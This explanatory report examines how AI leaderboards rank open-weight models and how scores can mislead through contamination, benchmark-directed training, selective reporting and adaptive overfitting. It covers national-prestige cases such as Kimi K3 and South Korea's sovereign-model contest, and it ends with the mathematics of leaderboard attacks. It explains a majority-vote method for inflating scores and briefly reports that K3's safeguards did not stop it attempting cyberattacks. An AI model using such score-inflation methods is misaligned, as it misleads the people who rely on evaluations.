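# Prestige, AI leaderboards and the reliability of rankings for open-weight models

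## What a leaderboard measures and how a ranking can mislead

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) or by people's votes on their answers. Most well-known leaderboards rank large language models, which produce text and computer code. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) note in *SOTA or Luck?* that organisations use these tables to choose models, researchers to claim records, and funding bodies to assess progress. These uses assume that a higher-ranked model is better. Whether it is depends on what the developers trained for, which results they published and how much luck affected the scores.

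### Why rank matters to open-weight models

Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, call "open-weight" the most precise term in use, since "open-source" also depends on the licence and on what else the developer discloses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the voting site Chatbot Arena, classifies models under the permissive Apache and MIT licences as open-source and models under Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma terms as open-weights. Anyone can download both kinds, so both are open-weight in the broader sense.

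Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, including 1.15 billion of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. The files are free, so price does not help users choose, and few people can try more than a handful. They rely instead on public signals. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes the usual ones, which are leaderboards and Hugging Face's own lists by downloads, likes and current popularity. Popularity is a weak guide, partly because automated software inflates download counts by fetching the same file repeatedly. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) describes a German sentiment classifier that ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by F1, a common accuracy measure, on one of the study's test sets.

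Lambert and Brand reason that a small lead in performance can create a large lead in adoption, because users of open models default to the best one. They note that the best Chinese open-weight model passed the best American one on Chatbot Arena in December 2024, and that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads the following summer, by a much wider margin. The inference is plausible, but other causes could also explain these trends. About three quarters of the downloads in their data went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which run on modest hardware and seldom top a general leaderboard.

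### Four kinds of table

The first table comparing a new model's scores with those of its rivals often comes from the model's developer. The developer chooses the benchmarks, the rivals and the harness (the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run a model on a test). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the industry's practice as putting the highest number in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is larger than chance would produce. Miller names Meta's report on its Llama 3 models as an exception, though some of the report's error margins are probably too narrow.

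Other boards apply a fixed benchmark to every entrant. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked only models with public weights. Its first version included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software engineering tasks and had 173 entries in Xu and colleagues' snapshot. Each entry is a model together with any agent software around it, so its rank applies to the combination. The questions on boards like these are often public and stay the same for years, which makes results easy to reproduce. But Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that this also gives the questions time to leak into training data.

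Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is the best-known voting leaderboard. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names, and later votes do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Visitors keep adding new questions, but there is no answer key, so a vote records only a preference. The company that runs the site earns its income by selling evaluations, including to the developers it ranks, and it lets those developers test unreleased models there under codenames.

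A composite index combines the results of many tests into one number. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The tests range from 40 to 3,000 questions, and at least one, a set of 657 office-software tasks, is private. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that the index may not apply directly to every use.

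The method behind the index also changes. In June 2026 GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, had the largest weight in Artificial Analysis' index, at 20%; the current version omits it. In August Artificial Analysis replaced several of the models that grade answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, and one model gained 2.7. A model can therefore move in the ranking without being changed itself. The total can also hide very uneven abilities. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model profiles, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general tasks, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Another composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, includes confidence bounds, which at least show how precise the total is.

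### How precise a score or a rating is

A benchmark score is a sample. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, so that another draw would have given a somewhat different score. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, each marked right or wrong, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool) is:

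SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The two tied leaders in Xu and colleagues' snapshot of SWE-bench Verified each solved 79.2% of the 500 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 75.6% to 82.8%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

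The formula can make the error look too small or too large. It understates the error when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, because they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading test, Miller calculated a standard error about three times the simple one. Treating two models' errors as separate can overstate the error of the difference between their scores, because models that take the same test tend to get the same questions wrong. If each score has an error of 1.8 points and the results correlate at 0.5, the error of the difference is 1.8 points, not the 2.6 that separate errors would suggest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

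Voting leaderboards need another formula, because their raw material is wins and losses. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), who launched the site with a post also titled *Chatbot Arena*, borrowed the Elo system from chess. Each model has a rating, and the difference d between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

P(win) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−d/400) )

A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update published later that year, describes the organisers' move from Elo to the closely related Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings change after every game and give recent games more weight, which suits a player who improves. A model with fixed weights does not improve, so Bradley–Terry finds the one set of strengths that best fits all the votes together, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.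 Arena rescales the result to the range of chess ratings for display only.

Sample output from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, shows how small the difference between ranks can be. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model from China, ranks seventh with 1,074 points. The fourth-place model is five points ahead, which means it would win about 51% of comparisons between the two. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank. A model's best place is one plus the number of rivals whose confidence intervals lie wholly above its own, and its worst is one plus the number whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. By that rule, DeepSeek-R1-0528 could rank anywhere from third to tenth, and possibly lower because the sample lists only ten models.

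### Five ways a rank can mislead

Both formulas deal with chance in an honest test of a single model or pair. A rank can also mislead for other reasons, and the examples below are invented.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. Suppose someone posts 60 of a test's 500 questions on a forum, with solutions, and a developer's web crawler collects the page for a model's training data. The model answers those 60 correctly from memory and solves 70% of the other 440. It scores 73.6%, which is 3.6 points above its true level. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites documented cases of direct copying, of paraphrases that text-matching filters miss, and of leakage through datasets derived from a benchmark.

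Benchmark-directed training, often called "benchmaxxing", means tuning a model to the style and content of a benchmark without using its test items. For example, a developer might write 100,000 new four-option mathematics questions to match the benchmark's format. The model's score might then rise from 60% to 72%, but fall to 61% when the same problems appear without answer options.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much training on tasks similar to a test can affect model comparisons. They compared 56 open-weight base models, which have had general training but no tuning to follow instructions. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar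 tasks, the gap shrank to about half a point on each test. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, which produced a large one.

Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and withholding the rest. For example, a company might test its model on twelve benchmarks, find it ahead on five and publish only those five. Every published number would be correct, but readers would get the wrong idea of how the model compares with others.

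Adaptive overfitting occurs when earlier scores on a test guide later choices, so the score on that test rises more than ability does. For example, a team might compare two training recipes every Friday on the same 500 questions and keep the better one. After forty weeks, the score might be up six points on those questions but only three on a fresh set, even though no test question entered the training data. The test influenced training only through the scores, which is why *BAITBENCH* distinguishes repeated queries to one held-out test from leaked data.

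The winner's curse is the tendency of the top score among many noisy scores to exceed the winner's true performance. Statisticians know it from auctions and clinical trials, and it can occur even when each model is tested only once. If twenty developers each enter one model with a true accuracy of exactly 70%, each score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, the top score will typically be near 74%. Xu and colleagues, who estimate and subtract this excess by resampling the tasks, stress that it persists on private benchmarks because keeping the tasks secret doesn't reduce sampling noise.

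| Cause | What happens on new questions of the same kind | Evidence that can expose it | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The score falls | Searches of training data, tests for memorised items | Not required |
| Benchmark-directed training | The score may hold, and fall when the format changes | Changed formats, equal practice for all models | Usually deliberate, not in itself misconduct |
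| Selective reporting | The published scores may hold | Records of the unpublished results | A choice to withhold |
| Adaptive overfitting | The score falls | Fresh test sets, logs of earlier tests | Not required |
| Winner's curse | The winner's score falls on average | Task-by-task results for all entrants | None |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that benchmark-directed training "is not a malpractice", and a developer can do it half-knowingly, by choosing a mixture of training data according to benchmark results. A lower score on new questions therefore does not prove cheating, and selective reporting is still possible when a score holds up. Developers still have a commercial incentive to score highly. Lambert (2026) remarks in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that the field has a much clearer method for it than for creating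 meaningful benchmarks.

### Three claims that people rest on a rank

The narrowest claim a leaderboard can support is that a model got a given score on a given set of questions. Anyone with the test harness, the questions and enough computing power can check this claim for an open-weight model, and it can be true even if the model had memorised every answer.

A second claim is that the model would also score higher than its rivals on new questions of the same kind. Contamination, adaptive overfitting and the winner's curse undermine this claim. Benchmark-directed training may not, because a model with a lot of practice at four-option questions is also better at new ones.

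Buyers and governments usually want a third claim, that the higher-ranked model is more useful or safer. Supporting that claim requires evidence of what Bean and colleagues call construct validity, the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the ability or property the test is meant to represent. In their review, 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered at least some such evidence, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. People also often dispute the definition of what alignment benchmarks measure, such as "harmlessness". Researchers nonetheless tend to report scores as though they were abilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

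Usefulness also varies with the user. A hospital that must run a model on its own computers may care more about size and speed than about two points of accuracy. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argues that no single ranking can satisfy everyone, and proposes that leaderboards publish model size, response time and energy use so that users can re-rank the entries for themselves.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and it is safer to consider each separately. Public documents show what a government or company gains from a high rank, which is evidence of a motive but doesn't prove conduct. Mathematical theory shows how much distortion could arise under stated assumptions, and statistical re-analysis of published scores estimates how much of a lead could be due to chance. Audits of submissions provide evidence about selective reporting. Re-tests on new questions can show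 that a score falls without identifying the cause, while a search for leaked test items can find a question in the training data without showing that it raised the score. Case reports may establish what one developer did, but not how common it is. Hidden tests, whose questions and answers developers never see, provide the most direct evidence on the second claim when outside evaluators run them, but they too need construct validity before they can support the third.

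## What governments, companies and funders gain from a high rank

Governments and companies often say what they gain from a high rank in press briefings, funding rules and launch announcements. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within two weeks, Chinese state media had cited its leaderboard position as a sign of national progress, and an adviser to the American president had cited its performance as a reason not to regulate AI. In South Korea, a benchmark score counted directly towards state support.

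### Rankings as evidence of national standing

K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported this as third place "in overall intelligence" in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The article then describes the adoption of Chinese models in Singapore and Malaysia and China's proposals for global AI governance. It also repeats a *People's Daily* figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight models. That is almost nine times what Lambert and Brand had counted on Hugging Face by March, so the two totals probably cover different things.

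Besides placing third, K3 ranked first on Arena's board for website code, where no open model had previously beaten all the closed ones. *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* (林, 2026), an article from a Guangzhou newspaper group, leads with that result. By October, after Artificial Analysis had revised its index, K3's index score had changed to 44.

Some rankings in the press measure usage rather than quality. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, publishes a weekly table of how many tokens (word fragments) each model has processed. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the first four places and processed 34.25 trillion tokens in a week, against 9.17 trillion for American ones. The article explains that the table counts usage and gives low prices as one reason for the lead, but a reader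 who saw only the headline could easily take the table for a ranking of ability. Within that week, usage of the first-placed model quadrupled and the total for American models doubled, and ability does not change that fast. A model can also climb such a table by using more tokens for the same task.

American commentators also drew conclusions about China and America from K3. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that China's lag, previously six to eight months, had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". K3 had outscored earlier American flagship models and trailed only the newest two. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, used K3 to argue against data-centre bans and government approval of new models, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race" (Axios,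 *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

The US government runs its own tests, and its officials have presented the results in similar terms. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the report was "clear that American AI dominates". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* is more measured, calling that later model the most capable from China at its release in November 2025, though still behind the leading American ones.

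NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a week after K3's release, found that K3's safeguards do not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Congressman Ro Khanna cited this finding in a letter to the Commerce Department, in which he also asks the department to justify blocking CAISI from publishing model assessments (Khanna, 2026). A former State Department official writes in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the government then held the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. Both accounts show that a department with a stake in national standing also controls when its evaluator's results come out. Selective reporting is therefore a possible problem with government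 tests as well as company ones, though neither account suggests that anyone altered a result.

The United Arab Emirates used an open leaderboard this way earlier. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 40B in May 2023, and the model reached the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. In a press release headline, the institute called it the world's top-ranked AI model, although OpenAI's GPT-4, then the best-known closed model, was not eligible for that leaderboard. The institute made a similar claim for Falcon 180B that September. For a small country, first place among open models was an affordable way to be seen alongside the United States and China in AI.

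### Public money in South Korea's contest

South Korea went further and wrote rankings into its funding rules. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build a sovereign model, one that gives a country its own AI capability. Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected* puts the budget at 200 billion won. The ministry planned to cut teams in stages, scoring each out of 100, with 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from a panel of experts and 25 from users.

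LG AI Research won the first round in January 2026 with 90.2 points. The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for building on existing open-source components without retraining them from scratch, according to the Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Digital Today's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* reports that NC AI, the other team to leave, had missed a benchmark threshold. NC AI therefore lost its state support because of a low score. The ministry later admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place.

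For the second round, in August, the ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test the four remaining models and made its index worth 25 of the 40 benchmark points. The other 15 came from tests by a state agency, the National Information Society Agency (NIA). *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the index scores, and a newspaper column, *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026), gives the totals.

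| Team | Model | Intelligence Index | Total out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 | Advanced |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 | Advanced |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 | Eliminated |

Motif had by far the best index score but lost. The ministry awarded roughly a quarter of a point per index point, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became a lead of about four points in the evaluation. *과기부, 독파모 2차 평가 점수 공개* (선, 2026) reports that Motif came last with both the experts and the users. It scored about 54 of the other 75 points, compared with LG's 61. If those results had stayed the same, the index would have needed a weight of nearly 40 points, instead of 25, for Motif to beat LG.

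At the briefing that announced Motif's elimination, the ministry also said that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the second-round results strengthened South Korea's position as one of the three leading AI powers. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry would raise its support for the remaining developers from about 768 advanced Nvidia processors to about 1,000. A high rank could thus help the ministry argue for the country's standing in AI even when it did not earn the developer further support.

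Motif filed an objection, asking for the detailed scores and for confirmation that users had judged the models without knowing who made them. The ministry replied that it had agreed on the criteria with the teams in advance, and it published the teams' totals that evening. Two weeks later, its agency dismissed the objection (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각*).

The contest also led to a dispute about training models to score well on benchmarks. AfterQuery, an American company, sells data and training methods for the areas where a model does badly on benchmarks. Industry sources said it approached several of the teams in July and offered to raise particular scores (서, 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*). AfterQuery later announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3 and listed the model's results on four benchmarks. Two of the four were in the index at the time,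 and a third had been in an earlier version. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, responded that the company had bought varied practice tasks to make the model more useful as an agent, and that higher scores followed from better performance (서, 2026, *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변*).

The available evidence fits both accounts. The ministry said Artificial Analysis had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting. But an industry source objected that the firm sees only a model's answers, which do not reveal how the developer trained it. *독파모 '벤치맥싱' 논란에 AAII 입장* (김, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis itself accepts that tailored training can raise a score without improving real performance. Motif's low marks from experts and users might suggest that its index score was inflated, but those marks partly reflected other criteria. The experts could award up to 15 of their 35 points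 for a team's wider impact and planned contribution, on which a start-up may do worse than a telephone company with millions of customers.

The NIA tests could not have confirmed a large lead, even a real one, because all four teams scored close to the maximum. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (서, 2026) reports a top score of 13.4 out of 15 and an average of 13.05.

Several Korean academics want the third round to rely less on any one benchmark. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (서, 2026), Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposes using the index as a pass mark or giving it a weight of 20–30%, and warns that a larger share would tune the national budget to a foreign leaderboard. The second round's weight of 25% was already within that range. People at two of the surviving teams have also called for changes to the weights, and one of them wants benchmarks to count for less. All three survivors scored at least ten points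 below Motif on the index, so they have a stake in how much it counts.

### Investors, customers and public buyers

Moonshot's reward came mostly from private investors. Four days after K3's release, China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) reported the index result alongside news of a planned share listing in Hong Kong. 林 reported that Moonshot was about to close a funding round at a valuation of around $31.5 billion and would seek a valuation of $50 billion in the next. By late October, Moonshot had reportedly completed the second round at about $50 billion and filed confidentially for the listing, according to Huxiu's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026).

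Moonshot's annualised revenue grew from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, before K3 launched. The company told China Daily that revenue increased severalfold after the launch. Demand was so strong that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after release. Moonshot charged 100 yuan per million output tokens for K3, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi charged 6 yuan for their models. Customers who pay that much more presumably believe K3 is better, and the rankings may be one reason. But they could also try the model themselves, and the investors could see the sales figures.

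Governments may also reward a high rank by choosing a model for public projects. Xinhua reports that the government-backed AI Singapore programme built its latest regional model on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Malaysia announced in 2025 that its sovereign AI system would run on DeepSeek. It does not report how either country chose, and licence terms, price and language coverage may have mattered more than rank. In September 2026 the South Korean ministry picked a consortium led by Naver Cloud, which it had disqualified in January, to build a sovereign model for cybersecurity. The losing bidder, a group led by SK Telecom, had come first in the August evaluation. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the choice to breadth of partnership, technology and strategy.

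A high rank may also help a laboratory recruit, though public documents seldom record why engineers take jobs. Downloads are easier to count, and if Lambert and Brand are right about adoption, even a narrow lead is valuable.

### Doubts in China and the influencer allegation

*Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese officials welcomed K3 as proof of home-grown innovation, but some developers and technology commentators in China were much less convinced. A common suspicion was that Moonshot had relied on distillation, which means training a model on the output of another. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, told 林 that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected American accusations of distillation by Chinese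 companies and added that the practice is widespread in both countries. K3's scores could be accurate even if the suspicion were correct, because the dispute is about how Moonshot achieved the model's ability.

The next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, drew complaints about cost. It appeared on 24 October and took fourth place on the revised index with 55 points, 11 more than K3. Moonshot cut the price per token by a third, but Huxiu reports that the model used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as K3 for the same task. A task therefore cost 7% to 60% more than before. The Chinese column *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题* (数智奔流, 2026) cites a developer who typed only "hello" and saw the token count reach 42,000. Two days after the launch, Moonshot apologised, restored part of subscribers' allowances and promised to reduce unnecessary calls to secondary agents.

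On launch day Elshayib, a user of the social network X, alleged that Moonshot was paying foreign influencers to promote its models and asking them not to label the posts as paid. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) mentions the allegation alongside the model's scores. Moonshot had not replied by the time of Huxiu's article on 30 October. If true, the allegation would be evidence of undisclosed advertising, but it would not cast doubt on the index score, because Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and does not count social media posts. Paid praise could more plausibly affect measures of popularity, such as downloads and lists of trending models.

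### Whether prestige distorts the scores

These documents show that people reward rank. Showing that the reward distorted a score would also require evidence that the developer changed its training or reporting because of the reward, and that the score rose by more than the model's ability. AfterQuery's offer to the Korean teams comes closest to meeting the first condition, but Motif denies that it bought the data for the score, and nobody has published results from before and after the data was used. An unnamed investor quoted by Huxiu blames Moonshot's aggressive fundraising and marketing for some of its product problems, but that opinion is about service quality, not scores.

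A direct test would compare how far similar models' scores fall on new questions when rank brings money or national attention and when little depends on it. None of the documents above reports such a comparison. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models have had more practice at test-like tasks, but they studied many kinds of developer without separating them by what they stood to gain. The two Korean rounds cannot isolate the effect of higher stakes either. The Artificial Analysis index decided no points in January and 25 in August, and LG fell from first place on the January benchmarks to last on the index, but by then the teams had built new models and Motif had only just joined.

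Commercial pressure could produce the same behaviour without any concern for national prestige, since a company preparing to sell shares wants a high score. 남 (2026), in *돈으로 사는 벤치마크 점수*, reports a worry in the Korean industry that firms able to buy expensive benchmark-specific datasets will take the top places regardless of real performance. A team that never looks at a leaderboard could also contaminate its training data with test questions by accident. If more problems come to light in open-weight models, that may be partly because outsiders can probe those models directly for memorised answers, but can usually test a closed model only through the developer's own service.

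Competition for rank also has benefits. To support its claims for K3, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and key parts of the software used in training. The Korean contest required teams to show their training logs to ten outside experts, and Ryu said that the gap between the teams' models and the world's best had narrowed between rounds. Launch posts sometimes include unfavorable results too. In the six Moonshot comparisons that Franzen reprints, K3.1 Pro beats both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in only three. On a test of scientific computing, it scored 38.1, against 63.3 and 68.1.

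The same model's progress shows why benefits and distortions are hard to separate. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long tasks at a computer's command line. The score rose from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and from 23% to 25% on the physics test CritPt. A developer would get this pattern by concentrating on making its model a better agent or by training for a particular benchmark. In the first case, the model should also do well on unfamiliar agent tasks.

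## The mathematics of testing many models on the same questions

A developer who wants a higher rank can test many versions of a model on the same questions and keep the best one. Computer scientists have worked out how far this can raise a score above the model's real accuracy, even when only the testing organisation sees the questions. The size of the increase depends mainly on whether the developer chose the versions before or after seeing any scores.

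### Models fixed in advance

Treat a test's n questions as a random sample again, so that a model's true accuracy is its score on the whole pool. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, covers a single model that the developer chose without using the test. The chance that its score misses its true accuracy by more than a margin m is at most 2·exp(−2m²n). For k such models, the chance that at least one score misses by more than m is at most k times that. Setting the total equal to d and solving for m gives:

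m = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − d, every one of the k scores lies within m of the truth. For 500 questions and d = 0.05, the margin m is 6.1 percentage points for one model, 9.1 for 100 models and 11.4 for 10,000. Going from 100 models to 10,000 adds only 2.3 points because k appears only inside a logarithm. An organiser could therefore test 10,000 existing open-weight models on 500 new questions and be 95% confident that every score was within about 11 points of the truth. However, k must count every model tested, including those whose scores the developer did not publish.

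### Models chosen after seeing scores

Developers usually test one version, look at the score and then decide what to build next. Researchers call this process adaptive data analysis, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the general study of it.

Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly, because it requires a fixed model and randomly drawn questions. If a team compares two training recipes on the same questions each week and keeps the higher scorer, it chooses its model partly for its fit to those questions, and that fit can accumulate.

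The proof can be repaired by counting every model the developer could have ended up with. Suppose a developer submits 100 fixed models, learns only whether each scored above half, and uses those 100 yes-or-no reports to build a final model. There are 2^100 possible sets of reports, so there are up to 2^100 possible final models. Putting that number into the formula gives a margin of 27 points on 500 questions, three times the margin for the 100 fixed models. With 500 reports instead of 100, the margin is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful.

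### A majority vote of random guesses

A simple example shows that the problem is real, not just a weakness of the proof. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) described it as an attack on competition leaderboards. The version below also flips every answer in the low-scoring lists, as later authors did. The test has 500 yes/no questions with secret answers, and the site reports the score of every submission.

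1. Submit k lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.
2. Flip every answer in each list that scored below half, so that a score of 48% becomes 52%. The lists now average 51.8%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the lists give, and submit the result.

Each list is only slightly better than chance on these questions, but the vote adds up the small advantages. On a typical question, the expected surplus of correct votes grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter grows only with √k. The final score is therefore roughly:

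test score ≈ Φ( 0.8 × √(k/n) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. After 100 submissions the combined list scores about 64%, after 500 about 79%, and after 2,000 about 94%. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) ran the same procedure on 1,000 questions and reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions, as the formula predicts.

True accuracy stays at 50% throughout because, on a new question, the vote combines random guesses unrelated to the answer. Picking the best of 100 random lists would typically give a score of about 56%, an effect called the winner's curse. The other eight points come from using the scores to build a new submission. Only this last submission depends on earlier results, so one round of feedback is enough to raise the score 14 points above true accuracy, well outside the 9.1-point margin for 100 fixed models.

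### The reusable holdout

The attack works because every score contains a little information about the secret answers. Dwork and colleagues proposed limiting that information with differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any single item in its data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is close to 1 when ε is small.

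For a test, this means that no single question has much influence on the published scores, or on anything a developer builds from them, whatever the method. The developer's next model therefore cannot depend much on any one question, and Dwork and colleagues proved that its test score is then likely to be close to its true accuracy. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) strengthened this result, giving the best possible version of the link between limiting each question's influence and keeping scores accurate.

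In theory, a site that publishes exact scores can accurately answer a number of adaptive requests that grows at most in proportion to the number of questions. Adding independent random noise to each score raises that to roughly the square of the number of questions. A far slower algorithm can handle exponentially many requests.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues turned the idea into a practical procedure called Thresholdout. The analyst can use a training set freely but can access a separate holdout set only through the algorithm. For each model, the algorithm compares accuracy on the two sets. If the figures differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted by much. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with noise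 added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of requests can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the analyst overfits only a limited number of times.

The researchers tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They then selected 500 attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and built a classifier from them. An ordinary holdout reported an accuracy of more than 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Thresholdout's estimates stayed close to the true accuracy. In another run, they made 20 attributes informative, and the procedure still found a good classifier.

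The experiment used weaker settings than the proof requires. By the theorem's formula, keeping 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence takes about 1.4 million holdout questions, even if the analyst overfits only once. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the values in the proof for direct use. A benchmark with 500 questions could still use the method, but it would have to rely on experiments like this one, rather than the theorem, to show that it works.

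### Limits on any scoring method

A better algorithm cannot remove the limit. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method with n data points can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive requests. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n². This limit matches the number Dwork and colleagues had achieved by adding noise, so their simple method is close to the best possible for the general problem. Both results assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

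The proofs construct an analyst who gradually works out which items are in the secret sample. The analyst uses a fingerprinting code, a tool for tracing a pirated film to the customers who leaked it. In Hardt and Ullman's version, each round consists of about n² requests, and accurate answers reveal one item. Encryption keeps the scoring algorithm from learning anything useful about items outside its sample. Once the analyst has recovered nearly the whole sample, they can easily find a request for which the sample gives a badly wrong answer.

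No developer behaves like this analyst, who also knows the whole population of questions beforehand. The data must also have many attributes, because a large enough sample of simple data would reveal the whole population. Steinke and Ullman showed that when the number of attributes is of order n², even unlimited computing power does not remove the limit. The theorems describe how the limit grows with n, so they do not give a safe number of submissions for a particular 500-question test.

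### The Ladder

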